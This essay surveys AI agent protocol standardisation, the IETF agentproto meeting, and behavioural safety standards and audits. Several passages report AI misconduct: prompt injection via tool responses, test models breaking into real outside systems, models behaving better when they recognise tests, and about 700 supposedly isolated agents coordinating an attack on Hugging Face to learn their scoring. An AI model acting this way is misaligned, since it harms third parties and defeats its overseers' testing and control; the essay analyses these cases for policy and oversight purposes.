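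Some attacks break no protocol rules. A tool can send a correctly formatted answer that contains instructions meant to mislead the agent. Dhamsania described how one compromised server can use such answers to make an agent misuse other tools that are sound. Full conformance to the protocol would not prevent this, because the fault lies in how the model treats what it reads.

### Many protocols at once

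*The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, October 2026) lists at least seven protocols besides MCP and A2A. Three share the initials ACP: IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Client Protocol for coding tools, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe. Engineers at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face have written one for finding tools and services. Another would move agents' traffic off HTTP, which the rest rely on, and the IETF has a proposal for a session protocol. David Mooter, an analyst at Forrester, told Branscombe that organisations were engaged in a "land grab".

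One can read this as useful experimentation. Nobody knew in 2024 what agents would need, and a single committee might have locked in the wrong design for years. Many of the protocols also do different jobs. The meeting request, for example, used MCP for the calendar and A2A for the supplier. The result resembles Farrell and Saloner's hybrid of committee and market, with the Agentic AI Foundation as a place to negotiate.

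The case for fragmentation is strongest where protocols compete for the same job. Branscombe pointed out that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services they find. Winning that control therefore brings a large private gain, and Simcoe's model predicts long delays when such gains are large. Each protocol also needs its own login rules, tests and libraries, and people who can review them for security are scarce. Zhou and colleagues expect MCP's login patterns to influence A2A and other protocols, but nobody has yet established whether the flaws in MCP's login patterns recur in them.

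Developers have also learned less from competition between protocols than one might expect. MCP's maintainers dropped sessions and redesigned Tasks because many people were using MCP heavily, and rival protocols would have divided those users. At this stage, having several protocols seems healthy when they do different jobs, but those that do the same job mostly duplicate work.

Protocols can reduce the duplication by sharing components. MCP's July version adopted W3C's format for tracing a request, which lets a company follow one tool call through several programs in a single record. An investigator who wants to know what an agent did before an accident needs that record to continue when the agent switches protocols.

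## The IETF takes up AI agents

Programs that use MCP over the internet send their messages over HTTP and handle logins with OAuth. Both are IETF standards, so the IETF had supplied parts of the agent protocols before anyone there proposed writing one. In 2025 some participants began to argue for a shared layer beneath MCP and A2A that would track a task as it passed between different organisations' agents. By July 2026 they had wide support for a working group but little support for its proposed scope.

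### From a first draft to a founding meeting

One of the first proposals, *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025), came on 5 May 2025, a little over five months after MCP's release. Jonathan Rosenberg worked for Five9, which makes call-centre software, and Cullen Jennings for the network equipment maker Cisco. They saw no clear need for new standards between users and agents, because people could already reach agents by phone, chat or video. But they thought protocols between agents might become the next layer of the internet, above HTTP.

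Informal side meetings followed in Madrid and Montreal. The Montreal meeting drew 125 people in person and about as many online, according to IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026). By then so many overlapping efforts existed that the IETF held a session, called CATALIST, just to coordinate them, on 18 March 2026 in Shenzhen. According to Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026), participants would survey the work at W3C, the Linux Foundation and the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP, then identify what the IETF could take on and which of its existing groups already dealt with part of the problem. The session was not meant to start a working group. There, Jennings (2026), in *AI Protocols*, said he and his colleagues expected to be ready for a founding meeting in July.

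Their plan kept changing. A draft charter that Raggett summarised for a W3C mailing list in January included a protocol for agents to work together, probably starting from A2A. The July charter dropped that protocol but kept a session protocol and a framework showing how the pieces fit together. It also added the exchange of voice, video and text between users and agents, which Rosenberg and Jennings had thought needed no new standard.

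In *Agent Communication Protocols*, Krishnan (2026) asked for the July meeting on behalf of nine proponents. Seven worked for Cisco, Huawei, Nokia or China Mobile, which build or run networks. None worked for Anthropic, where MCP began, or Google, where A2A began, although several had consulted those projects about what they needed.

The founding meeting came more than 14 months after Rosenberg and Jennings's draft. MCP's maintainers published two new versions in that time and a third five days after the meeting. If a session protocol entered a working group in December 2026 and took the 25 months that Simcoe measured for older IETF standards, it would be ready in early 2029. Even at their slowest pace so far, MCP's maintainers would have time to publish three more versions by then.

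### The counts in Vienna

The proposed group, agentproto, met for two hours in Vienna on 23 July 2026. The meeting was a "birds of a feather" session, or BoF, which the IETF holds to find out whether enough people agree on a problem to start a working group. Krishnan had expected 200 people, but the IETF attendance list has 368.

The chairs asked for eight shows of hands. The results appear in the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that co-chair Orie Steele used an AI agent to compile from the note-takers' record, the chat and the slides.

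| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place for the work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a working group form, with a charter based on the draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
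| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Many people must have wanted a working group while rejecting its scope. Only 56 of those who answered the question about forming a group did not say yes, so if everyone who rejected the scope also answered that question, at least 68 of them still wanted the group. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, warned against reading "correct" as "complete", since some people may have voted no because they wanted more in the charter. Speakers asked for additions, but several of the most detailed proposals were for the group to do less.

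The IETF prizes running code, so the counts on drafts and implementation matter a good deal. More than three times as many people were willing to write or review documents about the protocols as were willing to implement them. The comparison is a little unfair, because the chairs added the implementation question during the session and only 110 people answered it, compared with 194 for the question about drafts. An engineer can also agree to review a draft on the spot, but may need an employer's approval to build a product on it.

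Forty-two implementers could be plenty, since the IETF requires only two independent implementations for an Internet Standard and usually none for a Proposed Standard. But a layer beneath MCP and A2A is of little use unless the developers of those protocols adopt it, and it is unclear from a show of hands whether any of them were among the 42. Santosh Pallagatti asked why those developers would rebuild their software on an IETF layer when MCP and A2A already handled sessions and context at scale.

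There were some signs of interest. Dapeng Liu of Alibaba reported that David, from MCP, had proposed a change to the charter. Other participants were already writing agent software, and projects at the July IETF hackathon included a payment agent designed not to overspend and a benchmark for agent security.

None of these counts was binding, and the vote of 154 to 51 did not charter a working group. The steering group makes that decision, and the chairs still had to confirm the results on a mailing list, where anyone could object. The area director, Charles Eckel, promised a new mailing list for the work, which the chairs planned to use to revise the scope.

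### Whether agents need a new layer

The proponents' main example was a business trip. A user asks an agent to book one, and the agent passes the hotel to one company's agent and the flight to another's. Each may bring in further agents and tools. The user then asks to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. Every program working on the hotel has to stop, even in the middle of a large transfer, while the flight booking continues undisturbed. If the user drops one city from a tour of three, the agents also need to know which bookings belonged to that city and whether anyone has paid for them.

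The slides in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) set out why existing protocols fall short. HTTP treats each request separately, so it has no conversation to pause or cancel. WebSocket keeps a connection open but cannot end one activity on it and leave the rest running. Media over QUIC, a newer protocol for live media, is more promising but has no concept of an agent. MCP and A2A each manage context, but neither's method helps when a task crosses from one to the other. The proponents wanted a session layer that both MCP and A2A could use, placed between them and the protocols that move the data.

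Richard Barnes thought this looked like a problem for applications, not protocols. He asked for an example of such a layer in a simpler setting, and noted that established protocols such as HTTP and the email protocol SMTP don't support pausing and resuming either. Mark Nottingham asked why the protocol should handle this instead of the programs at each end. George Fletcher doubted that the problem was specific to AI.

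MCP's plans seemed to support the doubters. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that its next version would remove sessions just as the IETF was proposing to add them, though he later wondered whether he was reading too much into the word "session". Rosenberg instead took MCP's struggle with sessions as evidence that agents needed a better kind. MCP's maintainers dropped sessions mainly because sessions tied a client to one copy of a server, which is a different problem from coordinating several companies' agents. But their replacement favours Barnes's view, because it leaves the server and the model to keep track of a task without help from the layer below.

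Ted Hardie suggested standardising less. Older protocols, such as those for internet phone calls, set up a session between two endpoints, whereas agents have to carry a task's context across devices, companies and time. He wanted the charter to describe a way of passing that context on, which he thought would also reassure the developers of MCP and A2A that the IETF did not mean to replace their work. Rosenberg found this helpful. Brian Trammell warned that AI researchers would misunderstand the phrase "context propagation", and asked for the smallest set of functions that would make the new part work.

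A2A may already contain a starting point. Parisa Foroughi noted that A2A agents working towards the same goal share a context ID. Trammell replied that the IETF could define what such an ID means, so that it would fit into A2A and other protocols. Defining the ID would be much less work than creating a session protocol, and developers could adopt it without redesigning their software. The ID would not by itself stop a transfer or cancel a hotel room.

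The framework drew more criticism. Eliot Lear called frameworks a risk and recalled one that arguably nobody had deployed, though he thought this one might at least show what was missing. Krishnan defended it as a guide to combining work from other IETF groups. OSI's committees had also started with a framework, long before they had protocols for it.

### Permission passed along a chain

Stephen Farrell suggested that the IETF drop the framework, wait until someone outside the IETF had produced a proof of concept, and then decide which gaps to fill. His main worry was authorization. He argued that agents would have to pass around very complicated information, and that nobody had shown they could handle it safely.

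In the simplest use of OAuth, a user gives one program access to one account. In a chain of agents, the user's agent might ask a travel agency's agent for a room, and that agent might ask the hotel's. The hotel's agent needs proof that the user agreed to the booking, but it should not receive a token that also gives access to the user's calendar. Justin Richer pointed out that the next agent in a chain often needs wider rights within a narrower area, so authority does not always shrink as it is passed on. For example, the hotel's agent might need the right to change every detail of one reservation, but no rights over anything else.

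Withdrawing permission may be harder than granting it. Pamela Dingle raised the case of an agent that is no longer available when someone tries to end its session. If that agent has already given others permission to act, they may keep acting.

Several engineers were already working on alternatives. Kathleen Moriarty said that OAuth had turned out not to fit and that others had proposed replacements or extensions. Dick Hardt described one that groups many interactions under a single "mission". Hardie warned against using the same token both to show that an action belongs to a mission and to authorise it. An agent planning a trip might need to tell a hotel what the booking is for without being allowed to pay. A separate side meeting on agent security in March had discussed permissions across organisations, according to *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting*. So the problem was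 well known, though participants disagreed about how to solve it.

Jennings accepted that some uses might not be possible with reasonable security yet, but he saw that as a reason to do the work at the IETF, which is rigorous about security and privacy. Farrell's caution is closer to the idea of running code, and MCP's redesign of Tasks after real use supports him. But if the IETF waits, a weak design may gain so many users that the IETF can only make small fixes to it. Weiqiang Cheng wanted the IETF to form working groups soon so that it could keep pace with outside communities. Grace Rachmany asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework, and the minutes record no answer.

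### Agent behaviour left out

The draft charter excluded "agent behavior, decision-making, or planning semantics" and the behavioural security of agents from the group's scope. It listed preventing hallucinations as an example of excluded work, but allowed the protocol to limit their effects by asking the user for confirmation.

The charter covered some limits on what agents may do. A token might let an agent book a hotel for up to $300 a night, and the protocol might carry a request for approval before the agent pays. Krishnan expected the OAuth group to work out how to express such rules. But none of this would test whether an agent looks for ways around the limit, or whether it describes the purchase honestly when it asks for approval.

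Altanai Bisht objected to excluding behavioural security altogether. Bisht wanted the protocol to carry signals that would help applications detect misuse, such as fake calls, but did not expect the IETF to solve deepfakes. The request is reasonable, because an application cannot act on evidence that the protocol never delivers. The exclusion is also reasonable, because most IETF participants are experts in networks, and judging an agent's behaviour takes other skills. Under this charter, even a very successful group would produce better ways to carry permissions and approvals, but no behavioural safety standard.

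### Narrower work and the November meeting

Two people in Vienna complained that nobody had clearly defined "AI agent". Some other IETF work can proceed without a definition. The Web Bot Auth working group, for example, covers any automated program that visits websites. It is developing a way for such programs to prove their identity cryptographically, so that a website can tell a known company's program from an impostor. IESG's *WG Action* (2025) announced the group's formation on 23 October 2025, nine months before the agentproto meeting.

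The AI Preferences group is writing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, including whether developers may train on it. A publisher could put these preferences in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, or send them over HTTP with the page. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) points out that the group is not trying to enforce the preferences, check whether they are respected, or authenticate visitors. The group was still working on the specification in October 2026. Publishers and AI developers have opposing interests in the wording, and Simcoe's results suggest that such conflicts can slow even a narrow standard.

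Work can also start sooner in an existing group. At the IETF's meeting in San Francisco on 14–20 November, the OAuth group held a joint session with WIMSE, which works on how running programs identify themselves. Flanagan (2026) reported in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the two groups discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. If an agent creates a second agent to do part of a job, a service may need to identify which of the two is making a request. MCP's login rules already build on OAuth, so improvements to OAuth could reach agents without a new session layer.

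The same November meeting included a session on audit records for agents, called AUDIT. Kühlewind first requested the session on 22 May in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), but the IETF declined the request on 6 July. Since the IETF meets three times a year, missing the July meeting delayed the proposal by about four months. The session's 90-minute agenda covered use cases, a draft charter and the scope of the work, and excluded presentations of proposed solutions. It listed agentproto as related work but did not give its status.

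An audit record has to do more than an ordinary log, which a company keeps mainly for its own use. If a customer disputes a payment that an agent made after dealing with three companies, someone outside those companies may need to establish what the customer authorised, what each agent did and whether anyone has altered the records. An IETF architecture draft includes financial transactions and long-running autonomous agents among its use cases. In May, Kühlewind and a colleague told the OAuth group that the work would probably depend on that group's standards for authorization and delegation.

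Naveed Ihsanullah had raised a related problem in Vienna. Sessions end and login credentials expire, but an investigation may begin months later. An audit record is of little use unless it still identifies who was responsible for the agent. He asked whether the agentproto group would treat lasting ownership as a gap or assume that someone else was working on it.

Flanagan worried about the opposite problem, that records connecting an agent's actions across several services could reveal far more than a list of websites visited. An agent looking for a flight might have instructions about the user's medical condition, budget and need to attend a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs only some of this to make the booking. She also pointed out that a service can often check whether an agent has permission without learning who gave it. An audit format would therefore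 have to let an investigator connect the records after a dispute without letting every service connect them routinely.

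## Standards for how agents behave, and whether running code carries over

The IETF's proposed working group on agents left their behaviour out of its scope, so standards for it will have to come from elsewhere. Whoever writes them could still borrow the IETF's habit of building early, seeing what breaks and correcting the text. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Failures are visible. If a product departs from the specification, somebody soon notices.
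2. Adopters gain by complying. A company that follows the standard does better than one that ignores it.
3. Tests are objective. Any two people who run the same test get the same answer.
4. Revision is cheap. The authors can correct a fault and rerun the tests.

If all four hold, working software is good evidence that a standard is sound, and the standard can spread without a regulator. They hold fairly well for the parts of MCP that carry messages, but less well for its logins. All four are harder to satisfy for behavioural safety standards.

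### Failures that look like success

When two programs can't exchange messages, the work stops and the person waiting for it complains, but an agent can misbehave without stopping the work. If it books a hotel the user never asked for, the hotel receives the same correct messages as it would for a booking the user wanted. Such mistakes become harder to recognize as agents get better at using other people's systems. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. A visa website can check that every field contains a valid entry, but not whether a person wanted to apply.

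Security engineers could reply that they can't rely on visible failures either, which is why the TLS 1.3 group had researchers attack its drafts. An agent also leaves more to study than a broken cipher does, because its developer can keep a transcript of every step. This is a good reply, but it means that failures don't become visible on their own. Someone has to pay for the search and know what to look for, and the transcripts belong to a company that may prefer not to publish what it finds.

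### Harm to people who never chose the agent

The people an agent harms may not be its users. Suppose that making an agent ask before it contacts strangers would cost its developer $1 million a year in lost business and prevent $5 million of harm. These figures are only illustrative. The developer gains from adding the step only if:

s × 5 > 1

Here s is the share of the harm that comes back to the developer through lost customers, compensation or bad publicity. If s is 10%, the step saves the developer $0.5 million but costs $1 million, so the developer leaves it out, even though adding it would make everyone $4 million better off in total. If courts or insurers raise s to 30%, the developer gains a net $0.5 million by adding it.

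Customers do want some kinds of safety for themselves. A company whose agent deletes its files will look for another supplier, and a large buyer can demand evidence before it signs a contract. Standards that protect the user's own files and money might therefore spread much as interoperability standards do. Rules that protect strangers from spam or intrusion are likely to need the backing of liability, a law or a purchasing condition. Several of the best-known incidents of 2026 affected strangers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counted four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and noted that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments.

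### Tests that give different answers

A protocol's conformance test usually sends a message and checks the reply, which should be the same every time, but an agent may do a task correctly 99 times and fail on the hundredth. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. At a rate of 21%, a laboratory that stopped after five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing none of these actions.

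Rare failures need far more runs. If an agent passes n independent runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that:

failure rate < 3/n, approximately

Three hundred clean runs show only that the agent fails less than once in a hundred tasks. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs, and even then a service handling a million tasks a day could fail a hundred times a day.

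The result also depends on the setup. AISI deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. A tester who changed either condition might get a different, equally correct figure for the same model.

A more awkward problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. An agent can also mistake a real company's network for a simulated one, and may then do things to it that it would otherwise refuse to do. In the four incidents that Mascellino counted, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the systems it reached were real.

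Part of the premise still holds, because many rules concern specific acts. Two laboratories can check the record and agree on whether an agent paid a bill without approval. Developers can also compare how an agent behaves in tests with how it behaves in use, and treat a large difference as a warning.

Broad judgements are harder to make objective. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The reviewers had seen the private version of the report and much other confidential data. A threshold can't serve as a conformance test if well-informed people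 can't say confidently which side of it a model is on.

### Tests that wear out

Correcting a protocol takes little work, partly because most of the old tests remain useful. A test of how browsers display a heading may be just as good ten years later, but a test of agents can lose its value because the agents improve.

The ARC Prize Foundation introduced the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. People could solve all of its environments, while leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That improvement took eight months, less than a quarter of the time ISO allows a committee to reach the approval stage.

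Suppose a standard drafted in March had reserved its strictest rules for agents that scored above 80%. No model was close to that score then, so the rules would have seemed relevant only in the distant future. By November, Astra scored below 80% on one setup and above it on the other.

ARC-AGI-3 measures ability, so a high score is fairly easy to interpret. A perfect score on a safety test is ambiguous, because the agent may have become safer, its developer may have trained it on very similar cases, or it may have learned to recognise the test. Keeping the questions secret slows the last two but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good.

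New tests are easy to produce, since an AI model can write thousands of variations on an old one. It takes more work to make sure that a new test measures what it should, is about as hard as the old one and gives results comparable with earlier ones. Checking a result can take longer than producing it, as the attack on weakened AES showed. The premise that revision takes little effort is therefore true of the wording in a behavioural standard but doubtful for the tests it relies on.

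### What could stand in for running code

Running code lets strangers settle an argument about a protocol by trying it. The nearest equivalent for behaviour is an evaluation that strangers can repeat. Its publisher would have to give the exact version of the model, its instructions and tools, which safeguards were on, the number of runs and the scoring rules. The developer would also have to keep that version available long enough for others to repeat the test. A committee could then wait until two teams had obtained similar results before relying on a test, much as the IETF asks for two independent implementations of an Internet Standard.

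Incident reports would add failures that nobody had thought to test for. They are more useful with a record of how much people used the agent, because ten failures in a thousand tasks and ten in a billion call for different rules. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the US government's AI task force planned a system for AI companies to warn it early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Those reports could help standards writers, but only if the government passes on enough detail.

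Independent replication has begun, but under restrictions that protocol engineers would not accept. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR said that, apart from cases identified in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Secrecy was a larger obstacle later in the year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up their AI research. That reason is understandable, but it means other researchers cannot repeat the assessment, whereas anyone could run the attack on HAWK.

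Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR could not seriously check the company because it has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The essay responded to a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. METR had disclosed the social ties itself, and better access would still be worth having. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR needs Anthropic's permission to do its work, whereas two teams implementing a protocol don't need permission from each other.

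### METR's October review

Misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, shows most clearly how far present methods fall short. In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. It made this case in eight claims, one of which was that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely. It based that claim partly on experience with its earlier models.

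Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

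Limited capability is a poor basis for a standard because each new model may overcome those limits. Experience with earlier models has a similar weakness. If a standard had accepted the July argument as proof of safety, a company could have made the same argument for a much more capable model, even though the main premise was no longer true.

The review also gives a reason to be careful with published evidence. Anthropic left some examples out of the public report, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A committee relying on the public report would have rated the monitoring too highly.

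People can still write useful requirements now. A standard could require developers to state each safety claim separately, give the evidence for it, and let outsiders read the unredacted text. But it could not yet offer a test where passing shows that an agent is safe.

### Isolating an agent under test

Some safety requirements apply to an agent's surroundings rather than its conduct, and the IETF's method suits these better. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had connected the test to the open internet. The model was running without the cyber safeguards of a released product, as is usual in such tests, so safety depended heavily on keeping the test isolated.

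A standard for isolating agents would start with that connection. Before every run, the laboratory could try to reach outside addresses from the agent's machine and start only if every attempt failed. Because an outside partner had built the test, the standard would also need to assign responsibility for this check when two companies share the work.

Detection needs its own requirements. Anthropic identified the January incident only in August. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three other incidents but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company came across those runs while assembling transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This wider search found no further cases as serious as the four already known. A complete register of test runs and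 an alarm on outside connections would have made much of this work unnecessary. Anthropic told the affected organisations once it had found them, and the standard could also set a deadline for doing so.

When many agents run at once, an isolation standard would have to cover shared storage, messages between agents and access to the scoring system, as well as internet access. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation scored them. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and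 Behaved* (2026) notes that they pursued goals they could not have achieved individually.

It would also need a rule for tests that require some internet access, such as a list of permitted addresses. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access when Mythos 5 affected outsiders, and no longer enables it by default.

Most of these requirements can be tested objectively, because a machine either can reach an address or can't. Laboratories could share open-source isolation software, try to break out of one another's versions, and publish the faults they find. But capable agents will look for escape routes that no list includes, so even this standard would need regular adversarial testing and revision.

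### Who writes behavioural standards now

A government agency, a community of security volunteers, a start-up and the largest AI companies have each begun work on rules for agents or the models behind them. These efforts differ most in who can enforce the rules.

| Work | Author | Contents | Revision interval | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST, with other US agencies | Research, requests for comment and voluntary guidelines | None fixed | None directly |
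| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP, a non-profit security community | Ten types of security risk, with countermeasures | None fixed | None directly |
| AIUC-1 | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with corporate contributors | More than 50 safeguards for agents | Quarterly, according to AIUC | Audits of companies that choose certification |
| Minimum standards under the White House Accord | Six AI companies | Internal controls on advanced models | None announced | Company boards and hired auditors |

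#### NIST's initiative

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, launched its agent initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the initiative will support industry's work on standards, help open-source projects develop protocols, and research agents' security and identity. The first outputs were a request for information on agent security, with responses due by 9 March, and a concept paper on identity and authorization, open for comment until 2 April. Listening sessions on obstacles to adoption in particular industries were due to start in April.

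The subjects of the security request include human supervision, attack testing, monitoring and incident response, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). These go well beyond whether agents can connect. But a request for information sets no requirement that an agent could pass or fail, and the identity paper proposed a possible demonstration project. NIST promised guidelines and further work in the months after the launch, but gave no timetable for revising them.

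NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the planned guidelines as voluntary and the standards as industry-led. Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence purchasing rules and what bank supervisors expect. But unlike FIPS 140, the agent initiative has no purchasing rule behind it.

#### OWASP's list of risks

OWASP is best known for its list of common security flaws in web applications. In December 2025 it published a similar list for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The risks include an attacker redirecting an agent's goals, an agent misusing its tools or permissions, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, and failures that spread from one agent to the next. The last entry, "rogue agents", covers agents that depart from their intended behaviour.

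The OWASP list gives developers and auditors a common vocabulary, and its broad categories should age more slowly than any particular test. It doesn't specify how often an agent may follow planted instructions before a buyer should reject the agent. The list is voluntary, but other organisations can build it into standards they enforce. AIUC-1, for example, maps its safeguards to OWASP's categories. OWASP's web list has editions dated 2017, 2021 and 2025. Four years between editions would be a long time for agents, but OWASP could revise the newer list sooner.

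#### AIUC-1 and its quarterly updates

AIUC, a venture-backed start-up, launched its standard in 2025. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) lists six areas the standard covers: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and risks to society. An accredited auditor examines a company once a year, and technical tests take place every quarter. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author joined the consortium behind the standard, names Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle among the consortium's members.

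AIUC-1's quarterly retests are separate from its reported quarterly updates. Retesting a product against the same text shows a buyer whether the product has changed, but doesn't keep the text current. A wiki page titled *AIUC-1* quotes the company's own statement that it formally updates the standard each quarter. This is evidence of a schedule, but not of how much changes, because an update might replace outdated attacks or merely correct a definition.

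If AIUC keeps to its schedule of a new release every three months, with content fixed three months before each release, the formula for content age gives an average of four and a half months. The certificates may be less current. A company certified on the last day of a version could still hold its certificate a year later, when the content would be 18 months old, unless the quarterly tests had applied the newer versions.

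arc42's *AIUC-1* warns that the standard is a commercial initiative driven by one small company. The same wiki page lists the voice-AI company ElevenLabs both as a holder of the certificate and as a technical contributor to the standard. That could bring useful experience into the text, but a company that helps to write a test may also prefer one that it can pass. Lerner and Tirole's model of friendly standards bodies applies here too, since certification is voluntary and applicants can go elsewhere.

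Insurance could have the opposite effect. Drata notes that buyers can combine the certificate with AI-specific cover. An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes loses money if the tests are too lenient, so it has reason to care about the harm and not just the certificate. Whether this protects strangers depends on what the policy covers and whether the agent's owner is liable to them.

#### The White House Accord

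President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". According to Mascellino, the two-page text calls for internal controls on advanced models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep the models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.

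The original accord gave no dates. On 3 December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that they had also committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. The January deadline is 124 days after the original accord was signed, about half the time between MCP's two latest versions.

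Such a short deadline is possible partly because the companies are setting requirements for themselves and don't need outsiders to agree. The accord creates no regulatory duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, but independent experts wrote it.

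Standards that developers write for themselves can still be useful. The people who run the controls know where those controls fail, and a board that receives a critical report from an auditor may find it hard to ignore. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning them into law. But a developer that writes its own minimum can choose one it already meets, particularly where stricter controls would mostly benefit people other than its customers.

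The deadlines also require the companies to hire auditors a month before they must have standards for those auditors to apply. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments Stan listed include announcing a roadmap for the technical controls by 31 December, but not publishing the minimum standards.

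## Designs for a standards process that can be revised in time

The companies behind the White House Accord can change their minimum standards at any time because no law refers to those standards. A legislature could give safety standards for agents more force by writing them into law. But a law usually refers to one edition of a standard, so a better edition has no legal effect until officials change the reference.

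### Fixed and changing references

A rule can cite a standard by a fixed reference, which names a particular edition, or by a changing reference, which means whatever text is current. US federal rules normally use fixed references. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), a rule that incorporates a standard covers only the edition that the Director of the Federal Register approved. The rule must also state that edition and its date (eCFR, the government's online version of the code). To adopt a later edition, an agency must publish notice of the change and seek approval again (Counsel Stack, *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?*, 2022).

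Laws that cite a fixed version of a standard give companies certainty and keep officials in control of what the law requires, but they delay improvements. Congress found a compromise for toys in 2008, when it made a safety standard from ASTM International, a private standards body, compulsory. Each revision becomes binding 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the commission decides within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. Officials can block a revision, but they don't have to write a new rule for it to take effect. Congress could use the same method for AI agents, with shorter periods.

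The EU has a similar delay because each edition of a harmonised standard needs its own citation in the Official Journal. The quality management standard EN 18286 was cited 94 days after its adoption, and a revised edition would also be delayed.

### Two rulings on who owns the rules

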